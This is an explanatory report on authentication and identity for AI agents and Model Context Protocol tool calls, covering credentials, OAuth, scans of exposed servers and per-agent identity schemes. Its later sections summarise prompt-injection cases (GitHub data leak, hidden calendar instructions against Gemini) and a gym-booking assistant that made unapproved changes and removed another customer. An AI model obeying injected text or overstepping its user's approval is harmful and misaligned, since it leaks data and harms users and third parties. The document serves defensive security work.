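# Mandatory authentication for AI agents and tool calls: what strong agent identity would require

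## What does it mean to authenticate an AI agent or a tool call?

Authentication, in computer security, means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be. A person authenticates by typing a password, and a website by presenting a certificate to a browser. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are outside programs that read data, send messages, spend money or do other work on request. Each such request is a tool call. Whoever runs the tool must decide whether to carry out the call, and that usually depends on which agent sent it and on whose behalf.

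*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act toward complex goals with limited human supervision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, emphasizes that the model makes these decisions while the system is running, whereas ordinary software follows rules that its programmers wrote beforehand. This timing matters for identity because an agent's developers cannot list in advance every kind of request it will send, as the developers of a conventional booking program can. The model chooses each request after reading what the user and the tools have given it.

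### A flight, an expense claim and a hotel

Ana's company gives its staff an AI assistant, and she asks it to move her Thursday flight to Friday. The assistant calls the airline's tool server. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls. It also calls the company's expenses tool server to record the change fee. The later flight means another night away, so the assistant hands the hotel search to a second agent.

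Agents and tool servers need a common format for these exchanges. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard. The protocol's official guide, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user deals with, here the company's assistant. It contains one client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. Ana's assistant therefore runs one MCP client for the airline and another for expenses.

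The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server should receive only the information it needs. This protects Ana's privacy, but it also means the airline's server receives a request to change a booking without the conversation that led to it. The airline cannot check that conversation to see whether Ana asked for the change, so it has to rely on whatever proof comes with the call.

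Servers can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with it without a network. If the assistant needed an old ticket saved on Ana's laptop, a local file server could read it. A remote server runs elsewhere and takes requests over HTTP, the web's protocol, typically from many clients. The airline and expenses servers are remote. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) explains that early MCP could do without a login because, with a local server, the boundary of trust was whoever was using the host. Under the specification, local servers should still take any credentials from their environment, the settings a machine passes to a program when it starts. A remote server can't assume that requests come from the host's user, since anyone who can reach its address can send one.

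The hotel search uses a different kind of link. MCP connects an agent to a tool, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent request work from another and receive the result (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). The hotel agent may call its own tool servers, and a hotel may then receive a request from a program that Ana has never dealt with.

### Identification, authentication, authorization, accountability

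Everyday speech blurs the differences between identification, authentication, authorization and accountability. Identification is a party's claim about who or what it is, such as the name the assistant gives to the airline's server. Authentication tests that claim. The server does this by checking a signature that only the company's assistant could have produced. Authorization determines what the party may do. For example, the airline lets the assistant change Ana's booking but not her manager's. Accountability means that someone can later trace an action to the party that took it. If the finance department asks who paid for a seat upgrade, the log shows that the assistant did, acting for Ana.

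NIST defines accountability more strictly, as the ability to trace an entity's actions *uniquely* to that entity. If forty agents in Ana's company share one key, all their calls can pass authentication, but nobody can tell from the log which agent bought the upgrade.

Much of the existing guidance on authentication was developed with people in mind. One NIST definition covers a "user, process, or device", so it can apply to software. NIST's *Glossary* for its current digital identity guidelines defines authentication more narrowly, as a claimant proving control of something bound to a subscriber's account, and the subject is always a natural person. In early 2026, Booth and colleagues sought public comment on several questions, including what would count as strong authentication for an agent. The terminology in the MCP documents is also slightly confusing, because the framework they call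 "Authorization" covers authentication as well.

### One call, from prompt to result

Before Ana asks for anything, the MCP client for the airline requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a definition of each tool, which gives its name, its input format, and a description of what it does and when to use it. One tool might change a booking, given a booking reference and a new date. The host gathers the definitions from all its servers into one list that the model can read.

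When Ana types her request, the model reads it alongside the definitions and writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the details. The model sends nothing over the network itself; the host passes the request to the airline client, which packs it into a message with the protocol version and normally the client's name, attaches a credential if the server requires one, and sends it. The server matches the request to a tool and runs that tool. Tools often wrap existing services, as South points out, so the airline's tool server may then have to send a further request to the reservation system with its own credential. South found in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised that last step. The result returns along the same path, the host adds it to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action, perhaps the call to the expenses server.

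"Authenticating the agent" therefore ordinarily means authenticating the software around the model. The model produces text, and the host holds the keys.

The airline and the assistant can check four things about the call. The airline can check whether the call is made on behalf of Ana or someone else who has found her booking reference. It can also check whether the call came from the company's assistant or a stranger's script. The assistant can check whether it has reached the airline's tool server or an imitation that collects passport numbers. The receiver of any message can check whether someone altered it on the way, for example by changing Friday to Sunday.

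Passing one of these checks does not mean passing the others. South treats authenticating the agent and authenticating the user as distinct problems. An airline may be sure that a request comes from Ana's account without knowing what software is using it. *Authentication*, an IEEE overview, defines message authentication as checking that data came from its claimed source and did not change in transit. If the model misreads Ana and writes Sunday into the request, the message still passes that check. South also notes that a click on a button records a clear choice, whereas an agent has to interpret a sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. None of the four checks shows that the agent interpreted it correctly.

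### The name in the request

An MCP request has a field for the client's name and version. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, published a sample tool call for the July 2026 version of the protocol. The call is sent from a command line with curl, a general utility for sending web requests, and the name field reads "curl-client". The sender could enter the name of Ana's assistant instead, and the request would be just as valid.

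The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes these names as "self-reported by the sender" and warns developers not to rely on them for security decisions. The warning also covers the name a server reports for itself. The client's name is optional, whereas a server must reject any request that lacks the protocol version. The names are meant for display, logging and debugging. They can mislead in logs, since an investigator who finds the assistant's name in the airline's log has learned only what the sender chose to write.

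### Kinds of credential

Proof has to come from a credential, which is anything a party presents to establish identity or permission. Credentials differ mainly in what an outsider can do after seeing one.

A password is a string that a person remembers and types in. If Ana gave the assistant her airline password, the assistant could do everything she can, and the airline could not tell it from Ana. An API key is the software equivalent of a password, a long random string that a service gives to a developer or company, whose program sends it with each request. The key usually identifies the customer's account, but seldom the person or copy of the program behind a given call.

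A bearer token likewise works for whoever holds it. It is usually safer than a password because it expires and has a scope, a list of the actions or data it permits. A token for Ana's assistant might allow changes to one booking for one hour. Remote MCP servers can accept API keys or bearer tokens.

With any of these, the caller proves its identity by sending the secret itself, so a dishonest server, or anyone who finds the secret in a log file, can reuse it. A key pair avoids this by using two mathematically linked values, a private key that the owner keeps and a public key that anyone may have. The assistant uses its private key to compute a digital signature over a message, and the airline uses the public key to check the signature without ever receiving the private key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, so it verifies both the sender and the content. To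 stop an eavesdropper from replaying an old signature, the airline can send a fresh random value and require the assistant to sign that too. Key pairs can also strengthen tokens. Under proof of possession, the server checks that whoever presents a token also holds a secret key linked to it, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

A simpler method, the message authentication code, uses one secret key that both sides share. It detects changes to a message, but as NIST notes, it does not stop a party from later denying what it sent. Either side could have produced the code, so it cannot settle a dispute between the airline and Ana's company over who ordered an expensive ticket.

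A public key does not identify its owner, so browsers rely on certificates for TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". A certificate is a document that ties an identifier, such as the airline's web address, to a public key. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that others have agreed to trust. In ordinary web use only the server presents a certificate, so the assistant can confirm that it has reached the airline's address, but the airline gets no proof of who is calling. In mutual TLS both ends present certificates. This establishes which program is at each end of the connection and protects the messages between them from alteration, but it does not authenticate Ana.

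### Who plays which part in OAuth

OAuth brings the user in. It is the common standard by which a user lets one program use another service without sharing a password, and the official MCP guide recommends it as the way to obtain tokens. The user, or "resource owner" in the standard's vocabulary, is the person whose account is at stake. The client is the program that needs access. The authorization server checks the request, asks the user where necessary, and issues a token. The resource server accepts the token and does the work. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the MCP client the part of OAuth client and the tool server the part of resource server. In Ana's case the cast could look like this:

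| OAuth role | For the flight | For the expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana, as the airline's customer | Ana, as an employee |
| Client | The assistant, through its airline client | The assistant, through its expenses client |
| Authorization server | The airline's login service | The company's login service |
| Resource server | The airline's tool server | The expenses tool server |

Ana signs in on the airline's page and approves the access. The airline's authorization server then gives the assistant a bearer token to attach to every request, so the assistant never receives her password. The expenses server must refuse that token, because an MCP server may accept only tokens meant for it. MCP allows the authorization server to be part of the tool server or separate from it. South recommends separating them so that a company can manage logins and permissions in one place instead of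 relying on each tool server's homemade logic.

Before the login begins, the assistant also needs a client ID, an identifier it uses with the authorization server. The client ID is separate from the name in the request, and how much it proves depends on how the assistant obtained it. The authorization server then determines whether the token records Ana and the assistant as two parties or lets the assistant pass for Ana.

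MCP does not require any of this. The launch version left authentication to whoever built a server, an OAuth-based framework arrived in March 2025, and three more revisions, the latest in July 2026, tightened it (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The July 2026 text still marks authorization as optional. In May 2026, the NSA reported that many implementations omit authentication entirely. An airline's tool server could change a booking for anyone who sends a well-formed request and still comply with the specification.

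## Why is authentication recommended as a first step?

A tool server that accepts any well-formed request has to treat every caller alike. Most other controls a company might want over its agents require knowing the caller's identity, which is the main argument for setting up authentication early.

Permissions most plainly depend on authentication. The airline can write a rule that Ana's assistant may change only Ana's bookings, but it can't apply the rule to a sender it has not identified. Revocation, the withdrawal of access, also depends on authentication. If forty agents share one key and one starts buying upgrades at random, the airline can stop it only by cancelling the key, which also stops the other thirty-nine. A rate limit caps the number of requests one caller may send in a given time, so the server has to tell callers apart to count each one's requests. Network addresses are a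 poor substitute for authentication, because unrelated programs often share one and an attacker can move to another. Without authentication, an audit log records that someone changed a booking, at best with a name that the sender chose.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) extends the argument to agents that log in with a person's credentials. It points out that rate limits, anomaly detection and audit logs are all designed for credentials that each belong to one actor with fairly steady habits. Sharing a credential with an agent therefore weakens the protection of the person's account too. Suppose Ana gives the assistant her company password, and her account now shows her reading a few emails after breakfast and the assistant opening three hundred files at two each morning. A monitoring system that flags this activity will raise an alarm every night,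 while one that learns to accept it will be slower to detect a thief using the same password.

Authentication is also a practical first step because the techniques already exist. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo wrote in NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* that organisations can already issue credentials that change dynamically, cover a narrow set of actions and work only at the intended service. Safeguards inside the model cannot yet handle all the security problems that agents bring. A company can start on authentication now, while better defences against manipulation of the model still depend on research.

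Fisher and Galluzzo were less confident about consumers. Ana's company can give its own assistant an identity, but the airline has little control over the agents its customers bring.

### Which bodies rank it first

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is non-binding guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes how attackers can impersonate agents by stealing the secret keys or tokens that agents use to prove their identity to services and to one another. Theft is possible when an organisation leaves these credentials unchanged, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. An attacker who presents a stolen key then acts as a trusted agent, and monitoring software trained on that agent's normal behaviour may not detect the attacker until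 they do something clearly abnormal.

Their main scenario is about an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid friction, its owners give it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and review its permissions only once, when they install it. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to do anything the agent can do. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs record these as the trusted agent's actions.

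The agencies blame a combination of excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. But the attacker in this story never has to impersonate the purchasing agent, because the real agent carries out the attack, so a stricter login for that agent would have changed little. Identity controls would help elsewhere, for instance if the payment system refused any approval that did not trace to an authenticated employee.

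The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call it "critical" to adhere strictly to least privilege, which means giving each party only the access its task needs. They call identity "every bit as important". Their guidance has an appendix of prerequisites that starts with strong authentication, but the agencies group the items by stage of development and do not rank them. In the body of the guidance, they recommend a registry of known agents and mutual TLS, among other measures.

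The NSA, one of the six, published its own paper on MCP later that month, with access control first on its list of concerns. The agency found that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish between types of action, such as reading a record and deleting it. But none of the paper's nine recommendation headings mentions authentication by name. One recommendation is to sign messages, which is a form of authentication, and another is to scan networks for servers that work without a login. The rest of the advice is mostly about separating components, checking inputs, confining tools and keeping records.

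NIST calls identity a foundation. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest that a frank review of existing identity practices may be an organisation's most important preparation, but they do not place authentication above other controls. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, part of a guide to AI security measures, lists authentication first among six principles. RAND reproduces the list from a software consultancy, and the document gives no reason for the order.

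Only the OpenID Foundation explicitly ranks its recommendations. Its "single most important recommendation" is that agents have distinct identities instead of borrowed credentials. The Foundation develops identity standards, so it might be expected to think this, but its argument about monitoring does not depend on who makes it. The recommendation is also narrower than requiring a login, because an agent that logs in with a user's password passes authentication as that user, without an identity of its own.

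### What scans of live servers have found

Several groups have tried to measure how many tool servers don't require authentication. They usually connect to a server without a credential, request its list of tools, and count the server as open if it returns the list.

The newest figures are from 30 November 2026. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, analysed data from AllMCPs, a public directory that regularly sends such requests to the servers it lists. Servers in a directory are probably more likely to be intended for public use than servers on the internet as a whole. AllMCPs also lists some spam and duplicates, and it later removed 16% of September's 19,316 new listings for that reason.

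*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the security company Wiz, draws on the cloud environments that Wiz can observe. MCP was present in 80% of them, and about one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all the environments, had at least one server that anyone on the internet could reach. Unlike the other researchers, Wiz called some tools to see whether they returned data, but it did not try tools that write or delete.

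*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the best documented measurement. The team took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied properly. Two researchers checked 100 of these at random by hand and found one false positive. The team also counted servers that demanded a credential, so its percentages are shares of all the MCP servers it identified, not just the open ones.

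*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, reports a scan that had found 12,520 services by 28 April 2026, four days after collection began. By 6 May the company's dataset held more than 21,000, so any absolute count from this period goes out of date quickly.

| Study | Servers examined | Open to callers without credentials | OAuth | Static key or token |
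|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleinikov | 8,774 in a public directory | 53% listed their tools | 34% | 6% (API keys) |
| Wiz | Internet-reachable servers in cloud environments | About 70% listed all their tools; about 42% returned data | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers from search engines | 40.55% | 30.45% | 29.00% |
| Censys | 12,520 reachable services | 11,379 listed at least one tool | Not reported | Not reported |

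In the two samples that also counted closed servers, between two fifths and just over half of remote servers therefore reveal their tools to anyone. The share that would carry out a stranger's request is probably lower because, as Wiz notes, a well-built server can publish its tool list and still refuse an anonymous call. The drop from 70% to 42% in Wiz's data suggests that many servers do refuse or have nothing to return.

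Not every open server is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. Censys found one that appeared to expose a company's API keys, but concluded that it was probably a fabricated test or a honeypot, a decoy that researchers or defenders set up to attract attackers.

A minority of the exposures are very serious. About a tenth of the exposed servers in the Wiz data led to a sensitive system, and one returned a named person's retirement balance without any login. Zhou and colleagues found an internal customer database from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys counted about 90 servers whose tools, judging by their names, run whatever command the caller sends. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, has described automated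 probes that attackers use to search the internet for such servers.

It is less clear why so many servers are open. Wiz points to old software, since nearly all the servers it found used MCP's original version, which had no login framework. But Censys recorded the March 2025 version, which has one, on 89.4% of services. The two sides of an MCP connection negotiate the version, so the result may depend partly on which version each company's scanner proposed. If the Censys figure is closer to the truth, most owners had software that supported a login but did not turn it on.

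A server that requires OAuth may still implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common flaws were in dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server without human review. On some servers, an attacker could register a program with a return address they chose, persuade a user to approve it, and receive a code that can be exchanged for the user's token. The 119 were drawn from 2,428 OAuth servers in the study. The team kept only those with dynamic registration, then dropped duplicates, broken servers and ones behind strict company controls, so the failure rate among well-guarded servers may be lower.

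Sometimes the login itself is the vulnerability. In October 2026, IBM disclosed two critical flaws in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that Langflow had an automatic login, on by default, that gave full administrator access to anyone who requested it. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens it issued, but it still issued them to unauthenticated users.

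### Where "2,000 servers" and "8.5%" come from

A scan of approximately 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic found that all of them lacked authentication. This figure, more dramatic than any of those above, has circulated since 2025. Goldberg summarises the study in *Exposing the Unseen*, and *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for a new agent identity protocol, opens with the finding.

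Goldberg's team searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, using more than a hundred filters for typical traits of MCP servers. The team found 1,862 servers and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a credential. If the team chose the 119 at random, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 1,862 required a credential to list their tools.

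According to Goldberg, the team mapped servers that had responded to a greeting sent without credentials, so a server that demanded a login before replying would probably never have been counted. The study therefore shows that well over a thousand open servers were on the internet in 2025, but not what proportion of all servers they made up. The team also requested only lists of tools and never ran a tool. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* nevertheless reported that all 1,862 required no authentication and that outsiders had the same access as the agent itself.

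The security company Bitsight also provides a count rather than a rate. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization. Bitsight's *It's 2 AM* adds that hundreds would answer a stranger's queries as well as list their tools.

The meaning of the 8.5% figure for OAuth changed in a similar way. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) analysed more than 5,200 open-source server implementations for the security company Astrix and found that 88% needed credentials of some kind, 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. These are percentages of published code projects, each of which may run on thousands of machines or none. By June 2026, API Evangelist's *Week of June 21* (2026), a newsletter about software interfaces, was citing Microsoft for the claim that only 8.5% of deployed servers used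 OAuth.

Skverer was probably counting something different from what the live scans measured, so their results of 30% and 34% do not show that adoption has quadrupled since his study. Astrix reported that 79% of the API keys in the study reached the server through environment variables, which is how a server usually gets the key for the service behind it. The scans tested what a caller has to present to the server. An airline could require callers to use OAuth to reach its tool server while the server itself uses a permanent key to the reservation system.

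### Borrowed passwords and permanent keys

Those keys are part of a wider pattern. The OpenID Foundation considers credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing threat to agent systems, ahead of any new technical attack. Members of its group reported private equity firms whose assistants research acquisitions by logging in to email and document stores as one of the partners, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases the logs record that the human did the work. The members were describing their own industries and gave no counts, so their reports show that the practice exists in places where records matter, but not how common it is.

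NIST describes the same habit among individuals, who give an agent their personal or work passwords because that is the quickest way to give it access. People also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. An assistant running this way on Ana's laptop can open every file she can, and the company's systems have no record that it exists. Fisher and Galluzzo expect such arrangements to persist because developers like to work locally.

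Static keys are common because many services offer nothing better. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that when the service behind a tool does not support OAuth, the user has to supply an API key, often through a configuration file. The security company saw this in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, can work with a long-lived API key. An administrator creates the key, typically under a user's or a program's account, and uploads it to Microsoft. Copilot then attaches it to every request. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation noted that direct access to most commercial models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key.

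Moving to tokens does not help much if they rarely expire. The Foundation's members had seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents, which makes them effectively permanent keys. It recommends lifetimes of minutes for most operations. Overly broad access is a separate problem. NIST points out that companies have always given people more access than they need, and that an agent is more likely to use the excess. An agent quickly tries many routes to its goal and may find forgotten credentials that widen its access further.

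The techniques already exist, but a company can't use OAuth with a service that accepts only keys, and identity teams told the OpenID Foundation that they were getting days, not months, to connect agents to company systems. This could be a reason to start with authentication, since every new agent adds keys that someone will later have to find and replace. It is also a reason to expect many poor first attempts.

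### Authenticated agents that do harm

The strongest objection to putting authentication first is that many attacks on agents do not involve a false identity. One reader made this point in a comment under the NIST post, saying that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

Security engineers have long called one version of this the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with more authority than the people who send it requests, and it becomes confused when someone with little authority gets it to use its own on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that the employee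 could not have deleted directly.

Better authentication could have prevented this deletion. The agent had permission to delete the logs, but the employee who asked it to did not. If the system had authenticated the employee, passed that identity along with the request, and checked the employee's permissions as well as the agent's, it could have refused the deletion.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent with authentication. In this attack, text placed in an agent's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it reads as text, so it may treat a sentence in an email or on a web page as an instruction. The outsider never logs in as the agent or the user, and in every system involved, the agent appears to be doing what its user asked.

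The NSA's real-world cases include a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs involving GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work there for a user, and in this case the user had given the agent's tools access to all of their repositories. Anyone can post text in a public repository, and an agent that reads a stranger's post may act on it. A manipulated agent could therefore read confidential material in a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user's knowledge.

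The calls in this case pass all four checks from the airline example. They come from the user's account and the user's own agent, they go to the real GitHub server, and nobody has altered them on the way. They would still pass if GitHub replaced every token with the strongest credential available. The NSA locates the fault in authorization, because the user could not easily limit the tools to particular repositories or operations, and one grant therefore covered everything.

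In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant in Australia had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The incident involved no attacker. The user had wanted a class but had not explicitly approved that way of getting one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the incident as goal misalignment, specifically specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

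The Australian Signals Directorate did not report how the assistant had logged in. Even if the assistant had proved its identity perfectly, the booking system would still have let one customer's agent remove another customer from a list, because the fault was in the system's permissions or code. The directorate advises online services to scan software for such weaknesses and to authenticate users appropriately. It advises individuals to give agents low-risk tasks and have a human review their actions, although people who must approve every step soon stop reading what they approve.

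### Smaller damage, and a record of it

Supporters of putting authentication first can accept these cases and reply that identity makes the harm smaller and easier to trace. An agent with its own identity can have its own permissions, so an outsider who manipulates it gains only those. If the purchasing agent in the agencies' scenario had used the finance director's password, the attacker would also have had access to the director's email and salary records. Once someone notices the attack, the company can revoke that agent's credential without interrupting the director or the other agents. It can also find every action taken under that identity since the attack began and try to reverse each one. The OpenID Foundation points out that when a person and an agent share a password, investigators cannot determine which of them acted.

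The same reply applies to the gym. If the booking system had recorded the assistant as a separate party acting for a member, staff could have found the deletion, put the other customer back on the list and blocked the assistant without closing the member's account.

It helps only after someone notices that something is wrong. A manipulated agent's log accurately records which agent acted, for which user, and which files it read and wrote. In their purchasing scenario, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that such logs "appear legitimate" and delay detection. Wiz found the same difficulty with open servers. When a stranger calls one, the server sends its usual request, with its usual stored key, to the system behind it, so no login fails and nothing triggers an alarm.

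A reliable identity can even make a log seem to prove more than it does. Suppose a stranger's text in a forwarded email makes Ana's assistant send a customer list to an outside address. The log shows a verified agent acting for a verified employee, and an investigator who stops there will conclude that Ana ordered it. The text the assistant read just before the call would clear her, but an authentication record doesn't include it. The Wiz researchers recommend keeping agents' prompts and records of their tool calls for this reason, and add that many deployments do not have this logging switched on. Even when the text is collected, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents produce long, repetitive logs in which the relevant line is hard to find.

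### The case for starting with least privilege or isolation

If the worst attacks pass through authenticated agents, a company with limited time might do better to start by restricting what its agents can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can access only what its owner has allowed, and filtering outgoing traffic to block unapproved destinations. Neither of these two measures requires a server to know who is calling, and either could have reduced the harm in some of the cases above where a login would not have.

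Wiz recommends either adding authentication to an exposed server or narrowing the server's own credentials until they no longer give access to anything sensitive. For example, if a flight timetable server's only credential lets it read the public timetable, a stranger who calls it learns what is already on the airline's website. Requiring a login would add work without protecting anything.

The booking server, by contrast, serves every passenger, so its own credential must be able to change any passenger's booking. The airline can't limit that credential to Ana's flight without making the server useless to everyone else. The server has to restrict each call separately, so it must know whether the call is for Ana. Least privilege on a shared server therefore depends on authentication, though it may not on a server with one user or only public data.

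Authentication comes first on a shared server because finer controls cannot work without it. It is easy to stop too soon, though, because a company can install a login, as GitHub's users had, and leave every permission as broad as before. Most of the protection against a manipulated agent comes from the finer controls.

The NSA gives a reason for caution about delaying authentication, even on a server that holds nothing private. A developer might put up a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone might later extend it to handle information about the people or equipment at each location. The server would then hold sensitive data and still accept requests from anyone.

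## How could each agent be given an identity of its own?

To give an agent an identity, a company first has to decide what counts as one agent. Ana's assistant is a commercial product that relies on a model many other companies also use. Ana's company has deployed the product with its own instructions and tools, and several copies of this deployment run at once on the company's servers. One copy handles Ana's session and may start a sub-agent to compare fares. An identity could belong to any of these.

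Suppose Ana's new flight is on Sunday instead of Friday, and an investigator starts from the airline's log. What the investigator can learn depends on which unit the log identifies.

| Unit | What the investigator learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether other incidents involve the same model | Which company was running it |
| Product | Which vendor to ask about known faults | Which of the vendor's customers was involved |
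| Deployment | Which company is responsible, and whose instructions and tools to examine | Which copy made the call |
| Running instance | Which machine's records to read | Which conversation, if one copy serves many people |
| Session | What the model had read before it made the call | Whether a sub-agent picked the date |
| Sub-agent | Which step went wrong | Who started the sub-agent, unless the log also names its parent |

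The model is the least useful unit to identify when tracing an action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, points out that two deployments of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) share a model-level identity even when they behave differently. A developer may publish a model card describing the model, but the card can't prove that a particular company is running that model.

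Giving an identity to a narrow unit, such as a single installation, causes trouble when nothing links it to a broader one, such as the application. An August 2025 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes login services that gave each installation of an application a separate identifier. Someone who used Claude Desktop on a Windows machine and then on a Mac appeared as two clients, and an administrator could find hundreds or thousands of records for one program with no way to group them.

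In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors made an early proposal that tried to cover both levels. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an ID, and anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about the system behind it. They compared this to aviation, where an ID identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. The paper came out a few months before MCP, and much of the work since has been about how an agent can prove that an ID is its own.

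Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent parties with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### A lasting identity or a new one for each task

*From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a blog post on agent security from Unmitigated Risk, argues that an agent should get a new identity at the start of each task and lose it at the end. In the post's sample policy, an identity lasts thirty minutes and allows the agent to sign documents and read a calendar. Under this kind of policy, Ana's assistant could not reuse its access to her booking next week, and anyone who stole its identity could use it for at most half an hour.

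But if the assistant has a new name every time, the airline can't recognise one that caused trouble yesterday, and an investigator has to piece its history together from unrelated entries. There is also an engineering burden. Mark Novak, a reader of the post, commented that some outside service must certify every new key and would probably need "six-nines" reliability, which allows about half a minute of downtime a year.

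The choice is less stark if the company treats the identifier and the credential separately. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, requires each agent to have exactly one identifier that stays the same for the lifetime of that identity. It recommends that the credentials proving the identity expire quickly.

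*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an author at Anthropic, applies the same division to agents that may work in one team's chat channel for weeks or months. An agent keeps its identifier when someone renames it, and the platform never gives that identifier to another agent, so an investigator could trace one agent's actions over months. In the draft's example, the signed proof expires five minutes after the platform issues it, so a thief would have at most five minutes to use it. This seems a better default than a new name for each task, provided the log also records the session.

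An agent that is given a new identity still keeps its old memory. Unmitigated Risk supports its proposal with an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, in which researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar event. Gemini read the instructions when the user asked for a summary of the week. When the user typed "thank you" days later, Gemini followed them by switching on devices in the user's home. Replacing Gemini's credential between the two conversations would not have removed the instructions. The operator would have had to clear the memory or keep each session's memory separate, which the post also recommends.

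### Identity from the platform

Large companies can already issue identities to running programs, which engineers call workloads. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open specifications for these identities, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements them. If Ana's company runs the assistant on its own servers, SPIRE would work roughly as follows.

1. An administrator writes a rule. Any process that runs from the approved container image (a packaged copy of the program and the files it needs) under the travel assistant's system account gets the identifier "travel-assistant" within the company's domain.
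2. A small SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. The helper proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. When the assistant starts, it asks the helper for an identity, without sending a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection and looks up that process's properties.
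4. If the properties match the rule, the SPIRE server signs a certificate that ties the identifier to a new key pair, or a token that contains the identifier. By default the certificate lasts an hour.
5. The helper fetches a replacement before the certificate expires, so the assistant keeps working and nobody has to remember to renew anything.

The cloud provider identifies the machine, the operating system identifies the process, and the administrator vouches for the rule that links the process to a name, so the assistant can start without a permanent key in a configuration file. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents.

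The security of this identity depends on how narrowly the administrator writes the rule and on the type of credential. If the rule matches every process in the travel department's account, an intruder who starts a program there receives the assistant's identity. The ordinary SPIFFE token is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it, whereas using a stolen certificate also requires its private key.

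Kasselman and colleagues want every credential renewal to include a check on the agent and its surroundings, and they present short lifetimes as an alternative to revoking credentials. A stolen credential then expires quickly, but an intruder who has taken over the assistant's running process will keep receiving renewals until a check fails or an administrator withdraws the rule.

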